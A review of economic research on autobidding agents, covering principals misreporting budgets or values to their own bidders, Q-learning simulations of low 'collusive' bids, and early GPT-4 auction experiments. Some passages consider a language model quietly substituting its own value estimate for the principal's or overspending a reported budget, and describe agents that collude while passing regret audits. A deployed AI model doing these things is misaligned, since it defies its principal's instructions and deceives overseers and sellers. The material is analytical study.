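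The theory also does not settle whether several copies of one model count as one player or many. Guan and colleagues' planner sees every member's value and sets every bid. An agency that puts all its clients' instructions into a single prompt would come close to being such a planner. Two firms that separately use the same model do not share values or bids, but their agents may reason alike and choose the same low price without a history of threats. Whether they do depends on how the models behave, which an equilibrium calculation cannot determine.

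## Theory of when a principal gains by misreporting to its own bidder

The theory so far has treated each bidder's budget and target as given, but in practice a principal enters those numbers itself and can misreport them. A principal can sometimes gain by misreporting to its own agent, because the numbers also affect how rival agents behave. False numbers can lead the agent to bid worse for the principal's true budget and target, but the gain from the rivals' reaction can outweigh that loss.

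### A game between principals

Economists model a principal's misreporting to its own bidder as two linked games. Each principal first reports a budget or a target to its agent. The agents then treat the reports as true and bid against each other until they reach an equilibrium. Finally, each principal judges the outcome by its true limits. The usual model assumes that principals maximize value but find any outcome that breaks their true limits unacceptable, however much value it brings.

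A principal sometimes gains by misreporting only because its agent bids crudely. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a cost-per-acquisition target, which is the most a principal will pay on average for a sale or sign-up. An advertiser with a target of $4 has an agent that bids the target in every second-price auction. The highest rival bid is $5 in one auction and $1 in another, so the agent wins only the second. If the advertiser reported a target of $6, the agent would win both and pay an average of $3, which is below the true target. A better agent would win both auctions with the true target, because the $1 purchase offsets the $5 one in the average.

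The harder question is whether principals still have a reason to lie when their agents already bid as well as possible. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* calls an auction auto-bidding incentive compatible (AIC) if, in every equilibrium,

V(B; B) ≥ V(B′; B) for every true budget B and every other report B′

where V(B′; B) is the payoff of a principal whose true budget is B and who reports B′. The same condition applies to targets. It is strict, because the agents may have several equilibria to choose from. The worst outcome after a truthful report has to be at least as good as the best outcome after any false one.

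### How a smaller budget can win more

Second-price auctions fail this test. In the paper's example, two value maximizers compete for four ads, and each agent uses a single bid multiplier of at most 1. Advertiser 1 has a true budget of $20 and advertiser 2 has $49.

| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 | Ad 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |
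| Bids of 1 and 2 if advertiser 1 reports $20 | $1.47, $0.91 | $28, $18.20 | $21, $22.75 | $14, $91 |
| Bids of 1 and 2 if advertiser 1 reports $10 | $2.10, $0.22 | $40, $4.35 | $30, $5.43 | $20, $21.74 |

If advertiser 1 tells the truth, the agents can settle on multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91. Advertiser 1 then wins the first two ads, worth $42.10 to it, and pays $19.11. Winning the third ad would cost another $22.75, which it can't afford. Advertiser 2 pays $35 for the other two ads and can't afford another $28 to win the second ad.

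If advertiser 1 reports a budget of $10, the multipliers become 1 and about 0.22. It wins the first three ads, worth $72.10, and pays $10. Advertiser 2 pays $20 for ad 4, and winning ad 3 as well would bring its total to $50, one dollar over its budget.

The smaller budget works because it makes the first outcome impossible. To win exactly the first two ads with $10, advertiser 1 needs its rival to bid at most 48% of value, or the two ads would cost more than $10. Advertiser 1's own multiplier must be above 54%, or the rival could also afford ad 2. But with those multipliers, advertiser 1 bids more than $16 for ad 3 and its rival bids less than $12, so advertiser 1 would win ad 3 too.

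Advertiser 1 can also reach the better outcome by reporting honestly. With its true budget of $20, multipliers of 1 and 0.4 are also an equilibrium, in which it wins the same three ads for $18.40. Misreporting removes the worse equilibrium. It also saves the advertiser $8.40 compared with the better honest equilibrium, but a value maximizer doesn't care about that saving.

This small example depends on the single multiplier, because advertiser 2's agent would spend some of its unused money on ad 1 if it could bid separately on each ad. The paper's general proof avoids this problem by assuming very many very small ads, which makes a single multiplier the best way to bid in a second-price auction. The proof also covers other auctions in which a profit-seeking bidder does best to bid its value, including ones that pick winners partly at random, as long as they treat bidders alike and doubling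 all bids doesn't change who wins.

### Why a single multiplier makes honesty safe in first-price auctions

Now suppose a first-price auction sells the same four ads, each agent still uses one multiplier, and tied bidders can share an ad. If advertiser 1 honestly reports its $20 budget, the multipliers settle at about 0.36 and 0.43. It wins the first two ads and 45% of the third, for a value of about $55.70. If it reports $10, it wins only the first two, worth $42.10, so the false report reduces the value it gets.

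The general argument relies on the first-price rule that winners pay their own bids. If a rival raises its multiplier, a bidder may lose some ads, but the ones it keeps cost the same as before. So if two sets of multipliers both keep every bidder within its limits, taking the higher of each bidder's two multipliers does too. There is therefore one highest set of multipliers that all bidders can afford, and this set is the only equilibrium.

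When a principal reports a larger budget, the old multipliers are still affordable, so the new equilibrium multipliers are the same or higher. Prices therefore stay the same or rise, and the other bidders win no more than before, so only the principal that raised its report can gain. This means a principal never wins more by understating its budget than by reporting it truthfully. Overstating the budget either changes nothing or risks spending more than the true budget, so a principal does best to report truthfully.

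The first-price rule alone does not stop an advertiser from gaining by misreporting to its own bidder. An agent that can bid separately on each ad will offer just over its rival's bid, which is about what it would pay in a second-price auction. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* proves that, with many small ads, the two formats then produce the same winners and payments, and neither is AIC. Limiting the agent to a single multiplier protects honesty, but only by preventing the agent from bidding as well as it could in a first-price auction. An advertiser could get around this limit by splitting one campaign into several, each with its own budget and multiplier.

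A principal also gains less from misreporting when rivals compete hard for every ad. With two advertisers, the paper proves that both formats become AIC if the advertisers' values for different ads are closely enough aligned. The values in the four-ad example are far from aligned, since one advertiser values ad 4 at five times what the other does, but ad 2 at only half.

### When the agents could reach several equilibria

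A definition that compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying can make honesty look bad when an advertiser cannot choose between equilibria. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, propose two alternative tests. An auction passes the risk-averse test if the worst equilibrium after an honest report is at least as good for the advertiser as the worst after any false one, and the optimistic test if the same is true of the best equilibria. Either test lets an advertiser rank all its possible reports, which the original definition does not.

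Liaw and Zhu prove that second-price auctions pass both tests when advertisers report cost-per-acquisition targets. The proof covers any number of advertisers if agents can bid separately on each ad, but only two if each agent uses a single multiplier. It considers only reports below the true target, because a higher report could lead the agent to exceed the true target.

This seems to conflict with another example in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*. Three ads would bring advertiser 1 an expected 40, 30 and 20 sign-ups, and advertiser 2 an expected 10, 13 and 100. Their true targets are $0.60 and $0.70 per sign-up. If advertiser 1 reports its target honestly, it may win 70 sign-ups or 40, depending on the equilibrium. If it reports $0.40 instead, it always wins 70, according to the paper, so a cautious advertiser should apparently misreport.

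The papers disagree because they differ on how low the agents may bid. The earlier paper rules out bids below $1 per sign-up, while Liaw and Zhu rule out only bids below the reported target. Suppose advertiser 1 bids $0.90 per sign-up and its rival bids $10. The rival wins all three ads and pays $81 for 123 sign-ups, or $0.66 each, which is within its target. Advertiser 1 would have to pay $100 to win the first ad, so it can't respond. This is an equilibrium whether advertiser 1 reports $0.60 or $0.40, so its worst outcome is zero either way and the lie no longer helps.

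Second-price auctions pass the risk-averse test here because the worst outcome is already as bad as possible. Liaw and Zhu's proof for separate bids also uses equilibria in which winners bid unlimited amounts to keep rivals out, which a platform's software seems unlikely to do. The tests are trivial for budgets. Without a minimum bid, one agent can always bid an unlimited amount while the others bid zero, so the best outcome is winning everything and the worst is winning nothing, whatever the advertisers report. Liaw and Zhu therefore leave budgets out. If the cap on multipliers holds in the four-ad budget example, a cautious advertiser should still lie, because lying raises its worst outcome from $42.10 to $72.10, while an optimistic advertiser would be indifferent between lying and reporting truthfully.

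### Understating a budget to lower the price

The results above assume that principals only want value. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) allows principals that also care about the money they spend, or for whom each extra click is worth less than the last. Their agents still accept only a maximum bid and a budget. The agents then settle in a first-price pacing equilibrium, which is the single-multiplier equilibrium described above, with tied bidders sharing ads. Any set of reports leads to only one set of equilibrium prices.

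Suppose two utility maximizers with no real budget limits compete for one day's supply of identical ads. The whole supply is worth $10 to one and $8 to the other. If both report their values and set no budget, the first wins everything at a price of $10 and earns no profit. Feng and colleagues show that the following is an equilibrium between the principals:

| | Reported budget | Share won | Profit |
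|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser worth $10 | $2.47 | 56% | $3.09 |
| Advertiser worth $8 | $1.98 | 44% | $1.58 |

The price of the whole supply is the sum of the two budgets, $4.44. Neither advertiser wants to report more, because a larger budget would also raise the price of the ads it already gets. The first advertiser could win everything by reporting a budget of $8, but its profit would fall to $2.

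The seller loses more than half of the $10 it would have collected, and some of the ads go to the advertiser who values them less. The advertisers have not communicated or threatened each other, and they don't need to meet again, so this is not tacit coordination in the repeated-game sense. Their agents follow their instructions exactly. An investigator would find heavy bid suppression when comparing the $4.44 price with the advertisers' true values, but nothing unusual when comparing it with the declared budgets.

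The same market has an efficient equilibrium, in which each advertiser reports a budget of $8 and the first advertiser wins everything at that price. In general, Feng and colleagues prove a price of anarchy of 2 when principals pick definite reports, and an upper bound of 4 when principals choose reports at random or don't know each other's preferences.

The bound of 2 comes from considering a principal who wins much less than it should. If prices are low, that principal could gain by reporting a larger budget, so the situation isn't an equilibrium. If prices are high, other principals are paying them, and those payments count toward liquid welfare. The bound depends on principals being able to set a budget. If they can report only a maximum bid, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of bidders, because a principal has no protection against an unexpectedly large bill.

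Sometimes no equilibrium exists unless advertisers randomize their reports. Suppose two advertisers each value their own favourite ad at $10 and the other ad at $5, and each has a true budget of $5. If both are honest, each wins its favourite for $5. Either can then cut its reported budget to $2.50 and still win its favourite for less, so honesty isn't an equilibrium. Feng and colleagues prove that no other pair of fixed reports is an equilibrium either. If the advertisers were value maximizers, honesty would be an equilibrium. Whether a first-price auction with single multipliers encourages honesty therefore depends on whether the people behind the agents care about unspent money. Many presumably do, even if their software's objective doesn't include it.

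### Agents that learn from experience

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) follows agents as they learn to bid, whereas an equilibrium analysis assumes that they find an equilibrium. Each user tells an agent what an item is worth, and the agents then bid for identical items in thousands of auctions. The agents minimize regret, which means that over time no single fixed bid would have earned noticeably more than the bids they made. One standard method, multiplicative weights, gives every possible bid a weight. After each auction, it raises the weights of bids that would have earned more, then picks the next bid at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

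In a second-price auction between users with values of 1 and 0.5, the textbook price is 0.5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the high-value user's agent won nearly every time but paid only about 0.27 on average. It quickly learned to bid above 0.5, and from then on the other agent lost whatever it bid. Because all the losing agent's bids earned zero, the weights it used to choose among them stopped changing. Its bids stayed scattered between 0 and 0.5, tilted slightly toward the top by a few early wins, and those bids set the price.

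A low price that doesn't depend on the winner's value gives a weaker user a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a user with a value of 0.4 faces a rival with a value of 0.5. If the user is honest, its agent always loses. If the user claims a value of 1, the agents behave as in the simulation above, so the user wins nearly every auction at about 0.27 and gains about 0.13 per win, measured against its true value. The rival can make this unprofitable by exaggerating too, because the price is roughly half of the value the losing user declares. If the rival claims 0.9, the price would be above 0.4 and the first user would lose money.

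Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in a first-price auction, if the agents' bids settle into a stable long-run pattern, the user with the higher value almost always wins and pays close to the other user's value. Users therefore face the same outcome as in a textbook second-price auction, where reporting one's true value is the best strategy. The proof covers a broad class of learning algorithms that rarely choose bids that have done poorly in the past.

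This reverses the textbook ranking for people who bid directly, in which the second-price auction, not the first-price, rewards honesty. The ranking changes because the losing agent can learn more in a first-price auction. A second-price winner gains nothing by lowering its bid, so it keeps bidding too high for the loser to beat, and the loser learns nothing more. A first-price winner saves money by lowering its bid. When it bids too low, the loser wins an auction or sees that it could have, and gives more weight to its own higher bids. This keeps the price near the loser's value.

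Both results depend on how the agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work in which agents learn to bid their true values in second-price auctions if they first bid at random for a long time. In first-price auctions, low regret alone does not guarantee a competitive price. Suppose two agents with values of 1 always submit the same bid, cycling evenly through 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. The average price is only about 0.46, and each agent earns about 0.271 per round. No fixed bid earns more than 0.27 against this pattern, so neither agent has any regret. Kolumbus and Nisan note that one could build agents that follow such a schedule and return to ordinary learning if the other deviates. These agents would pass an audit that checked only for this kind of regret.

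A user can also gain by misreporting its value in a first-price auction that sells two ad slots, the second with half as many clicks as the first. Kolumbus and Nisan studied this auction with two users who have equal values. Their simulations and a formula fitted to them suggest an equilibrium in which one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other declares about 54% of its true value. The seller then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both users are honest, and the users keep the rest. Both users lose money if both exaggerate, so each would prefer that the other understate its value.

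Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) explains the general mechanism with an example about production. Two firms each have a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. If both tell their agents the truth, each earns 1/36. If one claims a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent produces less in response, and the first firm's true profit rises to 1/32. The false cost commits the agent to higher output, a commitment that an honest agent reacting only to the latest conditions would not make. When both firms lie, they settle on a claimed cost of 2/5 and each earns only 1/50. Mutual misreporting here hurts the firms and helps their customers, the reverse of the two-slot auction.

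### When the platform runs both the auction and the agent

An advertiser often uses an agent supplied by the company that sells the ads, and that company can see the advertiser's reported target cost before it decides what to charge. Li and colleagues ask what the company must do to make honest targets the best choice and to ensure that honest advertisers never lose by taking part. In their model of a market with many auctions, the average cost the company delivers must equal the reported target exactly. If a report of $6 led to an average cost of $5, an advertiser with a true target of $5 could report $6, stay within its limit and get more sales. The rule removes this incentive, but it also means that an advertiser's average cost is never below its stated maximum.

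The company might also change the rules after reading the reports, a case that Mehta and Perlroth (2023) study in *Auctions without Commitment in the Auto-bidding World*. According to *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, they show that an advertiser whose real goal is profit may do better by asking for a target-based strategy if it fears such a change.

An advertiser may gain by misreporting its goal to its bidding agent because a target price limits what the platform can charge. Suppose a click is worth $10 to the advertiser and the highest rival bid is $4. Under the announced second-price rules, the advertiser pays $4. But if it tells the platform to maximize profit at a value of $10 per click, the platform could introduce a minimum price of $9.99 and the agent would still buy. If the advertiser instead asks for as many clicks as possible at an average price of $5, the platform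 can't charge more than $5 without losing the sale. However, an agent that maximizes value may overpay for some clicks.

A seller that can credibly promise not to change its rules removes this reason to misreport. The other reasons in this section would remain, because they arise from how rival agents react under fixed rules. Kolumbus and Nisan expect that if a platform's agent favored the platform too much, other companies would offer advertisers a better one. An outside agent keeps the principal's instructions from the seller, although the seller can still learn a good deal from the bids.

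### What may change with a language model

The papers above study numerical agents or equilibria between them, so applying their results to language models is an inference. All the results assume that the agent accepts the number its principal reports, which a language model might not do. Suppose the user with a value of 0.4 writes in the prompt that the item is worth 1, but the model also has access to sales records that suggest 0.4. It could ask which figure is right, or use the lower one without saying so. If it never bids above 0.4, it loses every auction to the rival at 0.5 and the user gains nothing by lying. Misreporting a budget can fail in the same way. An agent that treats a reported $10 as a rough guide and spends $20 may bring back the equilibrium its principal was trying to avoid.

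Even an obedient model may face rivals that don't react as the theory predicts. The price of 0.27 depends on the losing agent continuing to bid at random because its bids don't affect its own payoff. A language model that has lost fifty auctions in a row might instead bid zero, and the exaggerating user would then pay nothing and earn the full 0.4. Or it might bid its full value of 0.5 every time, and the user would then win items worth 0.4 for 0.5 each and lose 0.1 per round.

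Principals may also have less need to lie to a language model than to a numerical agent. Numerical agents accept only a few numbers, so entering a false one is often the only way to ask for an aggressive strategy. A principal can tell a language model its true value and instruct it to bid high in the early rounds to discourage a rival. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that regret-minimizing agents have no "theory of mind", meaning they never consider how a rival will respond to punishment or reward. A language model might consider this without being asked. Honest reporting would then be safer for the principal, but the agent would do the manipulating itself, and it would be harder to predict whether this led to fiercer competition or a shared low price.

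A principal that misreports also risks a leak of the true figure. In the example with budgets of $2.47 and $1.98, a seller that learned the advertisers' true values could set a minimum price just under $10 and recover most of its loss. A numerical autobidder reveals information only through its bids, but a language model that can exchange messages might disclose the true figure if its prompt contains it. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents reveal or exceed their budgets in experiments. A principal could keep the true figure out of the prompt, but the agent could not then tell when a purchase was a loss.

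An experiment could separate these possibilities by fixing the principal's true value, varying only the value in the prompt, and calculating profit from the true value. Running it against both numerical and language model rivals would show whether any gain comes from the agent following its prompt or from how its rivals respond.

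## Simulations with learning algorithms that are not language models

Economists have simulated auctions in which simple learning algorithms bid against each other for up to millions of rounds, to see whether the bidders settle on a shared low price. Most of these studies use an algorithm called Q-learning.

A Q-learning bidder keeps a table with one entry for each bid it can make. The entry Q(b) estimates the profit, now and in the future, from bidding b. After the bidder bids b and earns a profit of r, it updates that entry:

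new Q(b) = (1 − α) · Q(b) + α · (r + γ · max Q)

Here max Q is the largest entry in the table, γ is the weight on future profit (the δ of the patience condition), and α sets how far each result moves the estimate. The bidder normally places the bid with the largest entry. With a small probability it explores by picking a bid at random. It starts with no information about the auction's rules or the presence of a rival.

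### Low bids without memory or threats

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two such bidders compete for an item that both valued at 1. Each could choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95, and after each auction learned only its own result. The competitive bid is 0.95 in both first-price and second-price auctions. The paper ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. In second-price auctions, the bidders ended at 0.95. In first-price auctions, both ended at the same, much lower bid, which varied widely between runs. The paper reports average revenue of 0.24 in one place and an average bid of about 0.3 in another, so by either figure the seller lost more than two-thirds of the competitive revenue.

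These bidders remember past auctions only through their tables, so they cannot follow a rule such as "bid low unless the rival bid high last time". Their low bids come from a cycle. If both bid 0.30, each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average. With γ at 0.99, the entry for 0.30 approaches 0.35/(1 − 0.99), or 35. Eventually one bidder tries 0.35 at random, wins outright and earns 0.65. After enough such wins, it switches to 0.35. The rival then keeps losing, so its entry for 0.30 slowly falls and it tries other bids until it also reaches 0.35.

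At that point each bidder wins half the time again but earns only 0.325, and the entry for 0.35 falls toward 32.5. The first bidder's entry for 0.30 is still near 35, because a bidder updates only the entries for bids it places. The first bidder therefore goes back to 0.30. If the rival does the same at about the same time, both are bidding low again.

Second-price auctions lack the downward half of this cycle. A bidder whose rival bids 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it gains nothing by lowering a high bid. In a first-price auction, the winner earns most by staying one step above its rival, which keeps the two bids close together and low.

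Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against others. Limiting exploration to neighbouring bids changed little, which counts against the idea that first-price bidders missed profitable bids because there were fewer of them to find. The starting point was not decisive either. When both formats started at bids of 0.40 with heavy exploration, second-price bids climbed to the competitive level and first-price bids stayed low. But an artificial pull toward lower bids suppressed bids in second-price auctions too.

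The bidders rarely reached 0.05, the most profitable bid for the pair, because that bid almost never wins while the rival is still bidding at random. They reached it more often when the researchers added negative bids, which amounted to sitting out. Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain when γ was 0.99, but low bids returned when γ was 0.999.

### Revealing the bid needed to win

When Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated a similar change. A bidder that learns its rival's bid can calculate what each of the 19 possible bids would have earned and update every entry. When both bidders are at 0.35, each calculates that 0.30 would have lost and 0.40 would have won outright. The entry for 0.30 falls, so neither bidder has a reason to return to it. In the simulation, bids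 climbed step by step to about 0.90.

This helps explain the competitive first-price results of Kolumbus and Nisan, whose agents also learned about every possible bid after each auction.

The same information can have the opposite effect on bidders with memory. In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues simulated a generalized second-price auction for two search-ad slots, one that brings five clicks and one that brings two. Three advertisers value a click at 3, 2 and 1. In the competitive benchmark, the second advertiser bids 1.6 and the third bids 1, so the platform earns 1.6 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 10.

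In one version, the platform revealed all bids. The agents remembered the previous round's bids and updated the entries for every bid they could have made. In the other, the platform hid rivals' bids, and the agents had no memory and updated only the entry for the bid they had placed. Hiding the bids raised revenue by 22%, from 7.20 to 8.76. Nearly all the difference came from the middle advertiser, whose bid sets the price of the top slot. That bid averaged 1.20 when bids were visible and 1.51 when they were hidden. When the slots instead brought 100, 3 and 1 clicks, hiding the bids raised revenue by 82%.

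When Decarolis and colleagues revealed the bids but removed either the agents' memory or their concern for future profit, revenue returned to nearly the higher level. They also forced the middle advertiser to bid 1.6 for one round. The lowest advertiser then raised its bid, which increased the middle advertiser's price, and all bids returned to their old levels within about five rounds.

That response resembles punishment, but these low bids can last without it. Bids of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 are an equilibrium of the one-shot auction, because no advertiser could do better by changing its own bid. The middle advertiser, for example, earns 2.8 in the second slot and would earn only 1 in the top slot. This equilibrium is worse for the platform than the benchmark.

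Q-learners bid low in some search auctions but not in others. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024) tested six combinations of advertisers and slots. Revenue fell below the competitive benchmark in three and exceeded it in three. When the agents started with better estimates, revenue fell below the benchmark in all six.

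### Reverse auctions

Governments often buy through reverse auctions, in which sellers compete for a contract and the lowest bid wins. In these auctions, coordination among sellers raises bids. In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Tai (2026) simulated two sellers with no costs. They could bid any multiple of 1/6 from 0 to 1, and they remembered the bids from the previous round. The competitive bid is 1/6.

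After 100,000 auctions, the average bid across 100 simulations was about 0.6. Tai reports that the sellers' average profits were three times the competitive level. Adding a third seller reduced the average bid to about 2/6, still twice the competitive bid.

Tai also looked for punishment in the tables from one simulation. If one seller had bid 2/3 and its rival had undercut it with 1/2, the first seller's table prescribed a bid of 1/6 in the next round. Tai describes this as only suggestive evidence of punishment.

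### Different algorithms, different rankings

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) reports six factorial experiments, which vary many settings at once to measure the effect of each. Two used Q-learning, two used contextual bandits, and two used budget pacing with a bid multiplier. Contextual bandits learn which bid has earned the most for a given value signal and ignore later rounds.

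| Bidding algorithm | Values | First-price revenue compared with second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Fixed | 0.8% higher (not significant) |
| Q-learning | New each round | 11.0% lower |
| LinUCB, a bandit that favours bids it has tried less | New each round | 19.0% lower |
| Thompson sampling, a bandit that acts on random draws from its estimates | New each round | 8.7% lower |
| Pacing with a multiplicative update | New each round | 9.0% higher |
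| Pacing with a controller that tracks total spending | New each round | 28.7% higher |

The experiment in the first row is the closest to Banchio and Skrzypacz's, yet average revenue was nearly the same in first-price auctions (0.819) and second-price auctions (0.813). Having four bidders instead of two raised revenue by 21% of its average, far more than any change of format did. The feedback effect did not reappear either. Rawat's estimates imply that bidders that updated only the bid they had placed produced more revenue than bidders that updated all bids, by about 0.07 overall and 0.03 in first-price auctions. The low bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations therefore depend on how the researcher sets up the learning.

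With pacing, budgets had the largest effect on revenue. Quadrupling them raised revenue by 94% of its average in one experiment and 72% in the other. Under the spending controller, first-price auctions earned more than second-price auctions mainly when budgets were loose. This is probably because agents with tight budgets spend nearly all their money in either format, while agents with loose budgets keep bidding high and pay their full bids when they win a first-price auction. A seller that switched to second-price auctions to fight suspected collusion could therefore lose money if its bidders were only managing their budgets.

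Rawat also tested for drift by measuring whether the multiplicative pacing agents bid a smaller share of value from one budget period to the next. The trend was close to zero over 90 periods of 1,000 auctions.

### Low revenue from bidders that want a high return

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and colleagues, Information Systems Research, 2026) gives another innocent reason for low first-price revenue. It considers bidders that maximize return on investment (ROI), which is profit divided by cost, rather than value or profit. This goal suits an advertiser that gives an agency a fixed budget, expects none of it back, and judges the agency by what each dollar achieved.

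Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values an item at $10 and lowers its bid from $5 to $4. If it still wins, its profit rises by 20%, from $5 to $6, but its ROI rises by 50%, from 100% to 150%. The lower bid reduces the chance of winning equally for a profit maximizer and an ROI maximizer, so the ROI maximizer has more reason to make it. In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid does not set the price it pays, so both do best to bid their value.

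With two ROI maximizers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a minimum price r, the equilibrium first-price bid for a value of v is

b = v / (1 + ln(v/r))

If r is 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.25, while a profit maximizer would bid 0.50. The study's formulas give an expected revenue of about 0.18 in the first-price auction and 0.34 in the second-price auction, a gap of 45%. With five bidders, the gap is about 6%. Each bidder in this equilibrium responds as well as it can to the others in a single auction, so the low revenue involves no coordination.

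Bichler and colleagues then tested whether learning agents would find this equilibrium. Three ROI maximizers drew new values each round and saw only their own results. Over 10 million auctions, three types of bandit algorithm all moved toward the computed equilibrium, and mixing the types gave similar results. The researchers did not simulate two bidders because, with their coarse grid of bids, two ROI maximizers in equilibrium both bid the minimum price, whatever the item is worth. These bids would look like perfect collusion to a seller that assumed its bidders wanted profit.

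An investigator therefore needs to know what bidders are trying to maximize before choosing a competitive benchmark. The study acknowledges that it does not show collusion is unlikely in real ad markets. Its simulated market never changes, and commercial bidders also have to estimate values and manage budgets.

### Collusion or poor exploration

Some economists argue that Q-learning agents only appear to collude, because they explore too little to discover that competing would be profitable. According to Rawat, Calvano and colleagues (2023) call collusion genuine if the agents have learned to reward cooperation and punish deviations, and spurious if they have merely failed to find a profitable deviation.

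Much of the evidence comes from simulated price-setting. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports an audit of Q-learning sellers that found no punishment scheme. As exploration fades, the sellers visit only a few combinations of prices, so their value estimates for other situations stay at their starting values or reflect only a handful of trials. A price cut after a rival deviates may therefore be an untrained response that only looks like punishment. Coordination also weakened steadily as the researchers increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200, which spread the same exploration over more situations. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) takes the opposite view, that Q-learners do learn to retaliate, and cites earlier experiments by Calvano and colleagues.

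Tai's evidence of punishment is open to the same objection. There are 49 possible pairs of previous bids and seven possible responses to each, so the table has 343 entries. The expected total of about 20,000 random bids per simulation therefore averages only 58 per entry, and entries for pairs that seldom arose would have received fewer. Tai gives the average as 408 because the paper divides the total by 49 entries instead of 343.

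Banchio and Skrzypacz's main simulations used even less random exploration. Their settings imply about 125 random bids per bidder in a million auctions, although inflated starting estimates also made the bidders try many bids early. In Rawat's Q-learning experiment, bidders that explored by picking bids at random did so tens of thousands of times in 100,000 auctions. This difference in exploration may be one reason the two studies disagree.

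However, fading exploration can't be the whole explanation. Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran 100 million auctions in which bidders kept exploring once every 1,000 rounds. First-price bids fluctuated but were low most of the time. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) finds that cooperation in price-setting can also persist when exploration never stops.

Another objection is that each firm has a reason to buy a better algorithm. A bidder whose rival bids 0.30 could raise its profit per auction from 0.35 to 0.65 by bidding 0.35, at least until the rival adjusted. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) makes a similar argument about prices. It finds that a firm responding optimally to its rival's choice of algorithm would not choose fading exploration. When both firms choose the best fixed settings, prices are erratic and only slightly above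 the competitive level.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that Q-learning sellers without memory that keep exploring at a constant rate coordinate less when they update prices at different times. This is because when one seller returns to a high price, its rival is still charging a low one. Banchio and Skrzypacz's cycle also depends on both bidders returning to a low bid at about the same time, so agents that rival firms run on separate schedules may be less able to keep bids low.

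Banchio and Skrzypacz's result does not fully support either side of the dispute. The low bids survive continued exploration and depend on how the two bidders react to each other, so they are not just a failure to search. But these bidders have no memory, so they cannot threaten each other. Whether bidders have memory matters for remedies, because revealing the winning bid can break up a cycle like the one between these bidders but could help bidders with memory detect and punish deviations.

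### What carries over to language models

Q-learners need many rounds to learn. Decarolis and colleagues ran some simulations for 15 million rounds, which would take about four years for a search term with 10,000 auctions a day. Some display-ad markets are much faster. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the New York Times website alone could sell more than 25 million ad impressions a day. By contrast, the prompts for the language model agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments include at most 100 past rounds. If these agents bid low after a few dozen rounds, something other than slow trial and error must be the cause, such as explicit reasoning about the rival or tendencies from training.

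Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders also have the same value and use the same algorithm with the same settings. Two firms that use the same language model may come close to this, but firms with different models, prompts or values would not. The item's value never changes in the simulations, so the bidders can keep returning to a bid that once worked, whereas an advertiser whose clicks vary in value has no single low bid to return to.

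Language models also combine two abilities that had opposite effects in the simulations. A language model that sees past winning bids can work out what other bids would have earned, and this ability restored competition between Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders. It can also remember what its rival did, and the agents with memory in Decarolis and colleagues' simulations used the same kind of data to keep bids low. The simulations therefore do not show which effect would dominate in language models, though Fish and colleagues have since had GPT-4 play a version of Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price game.

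None of these simulations tests misreporting. The learning agents send no reports to a principal, and Rawat's pacing software prevents bids above the remaining budget.

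## Experiments with language model bidders that cannot communicate

Only a few experiments have put language models into repeated auctions without letting them exchange messages, and the results differ. In some, the bidders held back, which left the auctioneer worse off. In others, their bidding did not change over time, or the buyers ended up paying more than at the start.

### GPT-4 in a repeated first-price auction

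Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid in the kind of first-price auction where Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners had settled on low bids. Both agents valued the item equally, at 1, 3.2 or 10 depending on the run, and a coin toss broke ties. The competitive bid is the full value, or at most a cent below it. The researchers collected the data in March 2024 from 24 runs of 300 rounds each, using a 2023 version of GPT-4.

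Every agent had instructions to maximize long-run profit and to explore many bidding strategies. In half of the runs, the prompt also included a reminder that a winner with a lower bid pays less and so earns more. In the other half, the reminder was that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction". Both statements are true of any first-price auction, and neither suggests coordinating with the rival.

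| Hint in the prompt | Average profit per agent | Implied revenue from a $10 item |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bids raise profit | 11.5% of value | $7.70 |
| Higher bids win more often | 0.6% of value | $9.88 |

The seller's revenue and the two agents' profits add up to the value of the item, so the revenue can be calculated from the profits. The seller lost about 23% of the competitive revenue with the low-bid hint, compared with more than two-thirds with Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners.

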